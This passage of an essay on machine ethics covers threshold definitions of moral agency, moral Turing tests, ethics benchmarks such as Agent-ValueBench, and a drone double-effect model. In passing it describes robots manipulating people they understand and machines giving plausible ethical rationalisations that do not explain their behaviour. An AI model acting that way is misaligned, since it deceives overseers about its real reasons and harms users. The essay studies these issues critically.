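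In these simple experiments, the stand-in for a person always followed the helper's advice, whereas a real person would probably stop trusting a robot after losing a few times. Reversing values that a system learned from data may also be harder than editing one line of code. But a robot that understands what people want can use this knowledge against them, however its designers wrote the program.

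Even the helpful version is ethical only relative to a list of facts. In the story behind the experiment, a person plays a shell game against a swindler, and the robot helps by using X-ray vision to find the ball. If the opponent were honest, the same help would be cheating, but the score would stay the same because it doesn't include the opponent's interests.

### A threshold on behaviour

Outsiders often can't inspect a program, but they can observe what it does. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition that needs only such observations. They treat morality as a threshold on observables, the variables an observer uses to describe a system. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and morally evil if any action violates it.

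The observer has to choose the observables and the threshold. Suppose a care robot receives 50 calls for help in a week. It answers 49 within four minutes and one after seven. It also falsely tells a patient that a pill tastes of strawberries.

| Observables | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Five minutes | Evil |
| Response times | Ten minutes | Good |
| Response times and false statements | Ten minutes, no false statements | Evil |

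The definition allows no exceptions, so one slow answer makes the robot "evil", although that is a strong word for it. An observer could instead use the robot's average response time, which is within the five-minute threshold.

According to Knoks and Slavkovik, Floridi and Sanders count anything as a moral agent if it can perform actions "that can cause moral good or evil". A robot can therefore be a moral agent without being morally good. Knoks and Slavkovik think this definition is best seen as stipulative, since some people would object that it includes simple animals and agents that nobody can hold responsible.

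Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, also judge agents from the outside, by comparing them with a set of ethical expectations. They think nobody can classify agents without assuming such a set, which they treat as a parameter that computer scientists do not have to justify. Their formal definition of an explicit ethical agent has three conditions:

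1. If the agent regards an action as permitted, it also permits every action that the expectations treat as ethically equivalent.
2. If the expectations permit an action, they also permit every action that the agent treats as equivalent.
3. The agent can perform at least one forbidden action that would not be evidence of a malfunction.

One of their examples is a robotic floor cleaner that meets a toddler at the top of some stairs. Suppose it can wait, clean another room, or push the toddler down the stairs, and that under the expectations the first two actions are both permitted and equivalent. A cleaner that regards only pushing as permitted can still meet all three conditions, provided that it doesn't treat pushing as equivalent to either other action and the manufacturer hasn't promised that it never pushes anyone.

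Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept that an explicit ethical agent may behave unethically, because their definition requires an ability to sort actions by their ethical status, not a tendency to choose the good ones. They want the category to help courts decide when a machine's choice, rather than a defect, caused harm. A customer who saw a machine labelled "explicitly ethical" would probably expect it to behave ethically.

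### Approval by observers

A tester can ask people to judge the machine instead of setting a threshold. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, which adapts Alan Turing's imitation game. Judges question a person and a machine about morality without seeing either. The machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell which is which.

This measures resemblance to people, who often behave badly. A machine that never lied might fail because its honesty showed that it was a machine. A machine might also pass by giving good ethical reasons that don't explain its behaviour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn that a machine with an advanced "rationalisation engine" could offer such reasons for most or all of its actions. Any finite set of observations also fits many ethical theories, so a machine can appear to follow a theory that its program doesn't contain.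 Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call this ethical imitation, and in 2018 they thought it was the goal of most engineering in the field.

A benchmark replaces the conversation with a fixed dataset and a metric for scoring systems on it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. They give several reasons:

- If the dataset records people's opinions, as the Moral Machine's does, a high score shows only agreement with those people.
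- If the dataset consists of moral dilemmas, it has no right answers to score, because philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.
- A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers. Researchers who build one for ethics therefore assume that moral realism is true and that they can find out what the moral truths are. Both assumptions are controversial.
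- Even if these assumptions hold, no dataset can include every rare situation. A chess program that reaches an unfamiliar position may lose the game, but a car in an unfamiliar situation may kill someone.

Their conclusion seems too strong. A benchmark needs a standard for its answers, but that standard can be mind-dependent. Correct spelling, for example, is a matter of convention, and teachers can still test it with a dictionary. A benchmark that misses some rare situations can also be useful, just as driving tests that miss them still keep some dangerous drivers off the road. Many moral questions, such as whether a care robot may hit a patient who refuses a pill, are not dilemmas.

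However, these replies justify only benchmarks that measure agreement with a named standard. Such benchmarks are close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend, since they would rather talk about an AI system's values than its ethics. They think talking about values makes researchers consider whose values a system has.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's values by its behaviour. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments and covers 332 dimensions from 28 systems of values, most of them familiar from psychological questionnaires. Each task creates a conflict between two values without naming them, and the agent's actions show which one it favours. A language model then scores the behaviour separately for each value, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each item in a list that psychologists have checked.

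The adherence score for a value is a weighted average of these points:

A = R · Σ w·y / (2 · Σ w)

Here y is the number of points for an item, w is the item's weight, and R sets the scale. Suppose R is 10 and the list for loyalty has two items with weights 3 and 1. An agent that gets 2 points for the first and 0 for the second scores 10 × 6/8 = 7.5 for loyalty. This score is neither good nor bad. Dong and colleagues score both sides of each conflict in the same way to avoid an implicit moral baseline.

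In one study, 14 language models had similar priorities. Among five moral values, care or loyalty ranked first for 11 of the models, and authority or purity ranked last for 10. Among a set of everyday values, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14. This similarity doesn't show that the priorities are right, since the models may have learned them from similar data. An observer who values privacy highly could see the same results as a reason to reject every model.

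Dong and colleagues report that the same model can show different values when it acts as an agent than when it answers multiple-choice questions. An agent's values also change with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and even more with added instructions that steer it towards particular values. Approval of a model in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

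### The right reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik also use their example of giving money to Doctors Without Borders to explain fittingness, which philosophers apply to responses rather than to actions alone. A donor who gives because people are dying "gets things right", but a donor who gives the same sum to look generous, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does not, even though the charity can help just as many patients.

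Knoks and Slavkovik use this concept, among others, to examine reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a strategy that maximises its expected total reward. They discuss three systems.

In a model by Abel and colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can act immediately or ask a companion first. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing is worth 3 if killing is ethical. If the wrong action is worth 0, asking carries no penalty, and both possibilities are equally likely, then the expected reward is 0.5 for baking immediately, 1.5 for killing immediately, and 2 for asking first. The agent learns to ask and then do whichever action the companion says is ethical, which may be killing three people.

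Knoks and Slavkovik consider this strategy only incidentally moral, because the agent adopts it to maximise expected reward. This criticism may be too harsh, since the reward in the example represents ethical value and a conscientious person who was unsure would also ask first. A moral standard that could make killing three people right is harder to defend.

In the second system, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned one strategy from demonstrations and another by maximising its points, and the program switched between them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards learned from the demonstrations mix ordinary game points with the intended moral penalties. Since no part of the system represents morality separately, they see no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral.

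Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a separate reward for each value and rank the values in a strict order. Knoks and Slavkovik find this more promising, because separate rewards can represent separate moral reasons. But they object that the order is fixed, while the importance of a reason can vary with the situation. A drowning child's welfare outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than a child's welfare. They also object that one of the values is the agent's own achievement, which they would class as self-interest.

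Finding out what reasons an agent responds to is difficult. One test is to remove a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. A drone that blocks a missile to protect civilians should let the missile pass once they have left, while a drone that blocks every missile will still block it. This test rules out some explanations, but two agents could behave identically in every case and still have different reasons. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had the same difficulty with intentions, which they consider crucial to double effect whatever the consequences.

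Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't settle whether it is ethical either. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that someone who serves a vegan lunch can satisfy us by saying it seemed right, but that we would expect more from a machine. Even if an engineer could identify an agent's reasons with certainty, someone would still have to judge whether they were the right ones.

### Three drone choices changed together

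All four claims depend on inputs that someone has to choose, and changing one input at a time can hide how they interact. The next table therefore varies three choices together in the drone model: whether the drone's destruction is bad or neutral, whether it is a means of saving the civilians or a side effect, and which aggregation criterion the program uses. The rest of the model is as Bonnemains and colleagues published it, and an undamaged drone still counts as a benefit. The table gives verdicts only for the doctrine of double effect.

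| Drone's destruction | Causal role | Criterion | Block the missile | Pursue the goal | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Means | EachForOne | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Published |
| Bad | Means | OneForEach | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Published |
| Bad | Side effect | EachForOne | Acceptable | Acceptable | Own calculation |
| Bad | Side effect | OneForEach | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Own calculation |
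| Neutral | Means | EachForOne | Acceptable | Acceptable | Own calculation |
| Neutral | Means | OneForEach | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Own calculation |
| Neutral | Side effect | EachForOne | Acceptable | Acceptable | Own calculation |
| Neutral | Side effect | OneForEach | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Own calculation |

Of the eight versions, both decisions are acceptable in three, only blocking is acceptable in three, only pursuing the goal is acceptable in one, and neither is acceptable in one. Blocking is unacceptable only if the drone's destruction is both bad and a means. If the destruction is neutral, its causal role makes no difference, because the doctrine of double effect forbids only harmful means. The criterion affects only the verdict on pursuing the goal.

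Blocking is acceptable in six of the eight versions, but this doesn't make it 75% likely to be right, because the versions aren't equally plausible. OneForEach is hard to defend as a test of proportionality, as the example of the scratched paint showed. Without it, four versions remain. Pursuing the goal is acceptable in all four and blocking in only three, so the more stable verdict would be that the drone may let the missile hit the civilians.

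That stability depends on the assumption, shared by all eight versions, that harm to the civilians is proportional to an undamaged factory. If a modeller rejects this assumption and also considers the harm disproportionate to the other two benefits, pursuing the goal is unacceptable in every version.

### A claim that names its inputs

A claim about a decision would be easier to assess if it named the inputs behind it. It could have this form:

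*Given facts F, labels L and rankings P, all based on reference R, decision D is acceptable under framework T with aggregation criterion K.*

The facts should include judgements about causes, and the rankings judgements about proportionality. The published double effect verdict on pursuing the drone's goal can be stated in this form.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | The state of the humans, drone, goal and factory; harm to the humans is not a means to any benefit |
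| Labels | The decision is good; harm to the humans is bad; the undamaged drone, the reached goal and the undamaged factory are good |
| Rankings | Harm to the humans is proportional to an undamaged factory |
| Criterion | EachForOne |
| Framework | Double effect, as Bonnemains and colleagues formalise it |
| Reference | The judgement of the three researchers |
| Verdict | Pursuing the goal is acceptable |

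A claim about a whole agent also has to specify the situations it covers and the evidence that the agent makes only acceptable decisions in them. The evidence could be a proof or a record of tests. For a language model, the claim should specify the harness as well.

A critic can object that such claims are empty, because a manufacturer can always find inputs that make its product ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive robot, for example, behaves acceptably if its inputs label the person's losses as good.

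The claims have some content, since they can be false. Anyone who says that double effect, given the published inputs, accepts blocking the missile has made a mistake that a reader can find by checking the calculation. The aggressive robot's manufacturer would also have to state openly that it counts people's losses as good, which would probably put off buyers. Still, the critic is right that it is often easy to find inputs that support a given verdict.

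A stronger claim is that decision D is acceptable for every i in I, where I is the set of all defensible combinations of inputs. Suppose the drone could also save fuel by firing on the civilians itself. Bonnemains and colleagues give killing as their example of a bad decision, so double effect rejects this option in all eight versions, whatever the criterion or the status of the drone's destruction. This verdict is more informative than a verdict on blocking the missile that changes when one label changes.

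The word "defensible" matters because it limits which inputs belong in the set I. If I contained every combination that a programmer could enter, no decision would pass, because every decision would be labelled bad under some combination. If I contained only the manufacturer's preferred inputs, the claim would be no stronger than the original one. A manufacturer could also make a verdict look stable by varying inputs that have no effect on it. For example, the double effect calculation does not use the ranking of humans above goods, so including the reverse ranking would turn eight versions into sixteen without testing anything new.

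People therefore have to judge which inputs are defensible, and they become part of the reference. Although the critic can say that this only moves the subjective choice, ruling out bad inputs often takes less judgement than finding the single best set. For example, we can reject a label that counts people's losses as good, or a criterion by which an extra scratch justifies an attack, without knowing whether the drone's destruction is a means or a side effect.

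Other inputs are harder to rule out. A military planner may find it reasonable to treat some harm to civilians as proportional to protecting a munitions factory, while the people living near the supply shed may consider that indefensible. They could agree that every calculation is correct and still disagree about whether the drone may pursue its goal.
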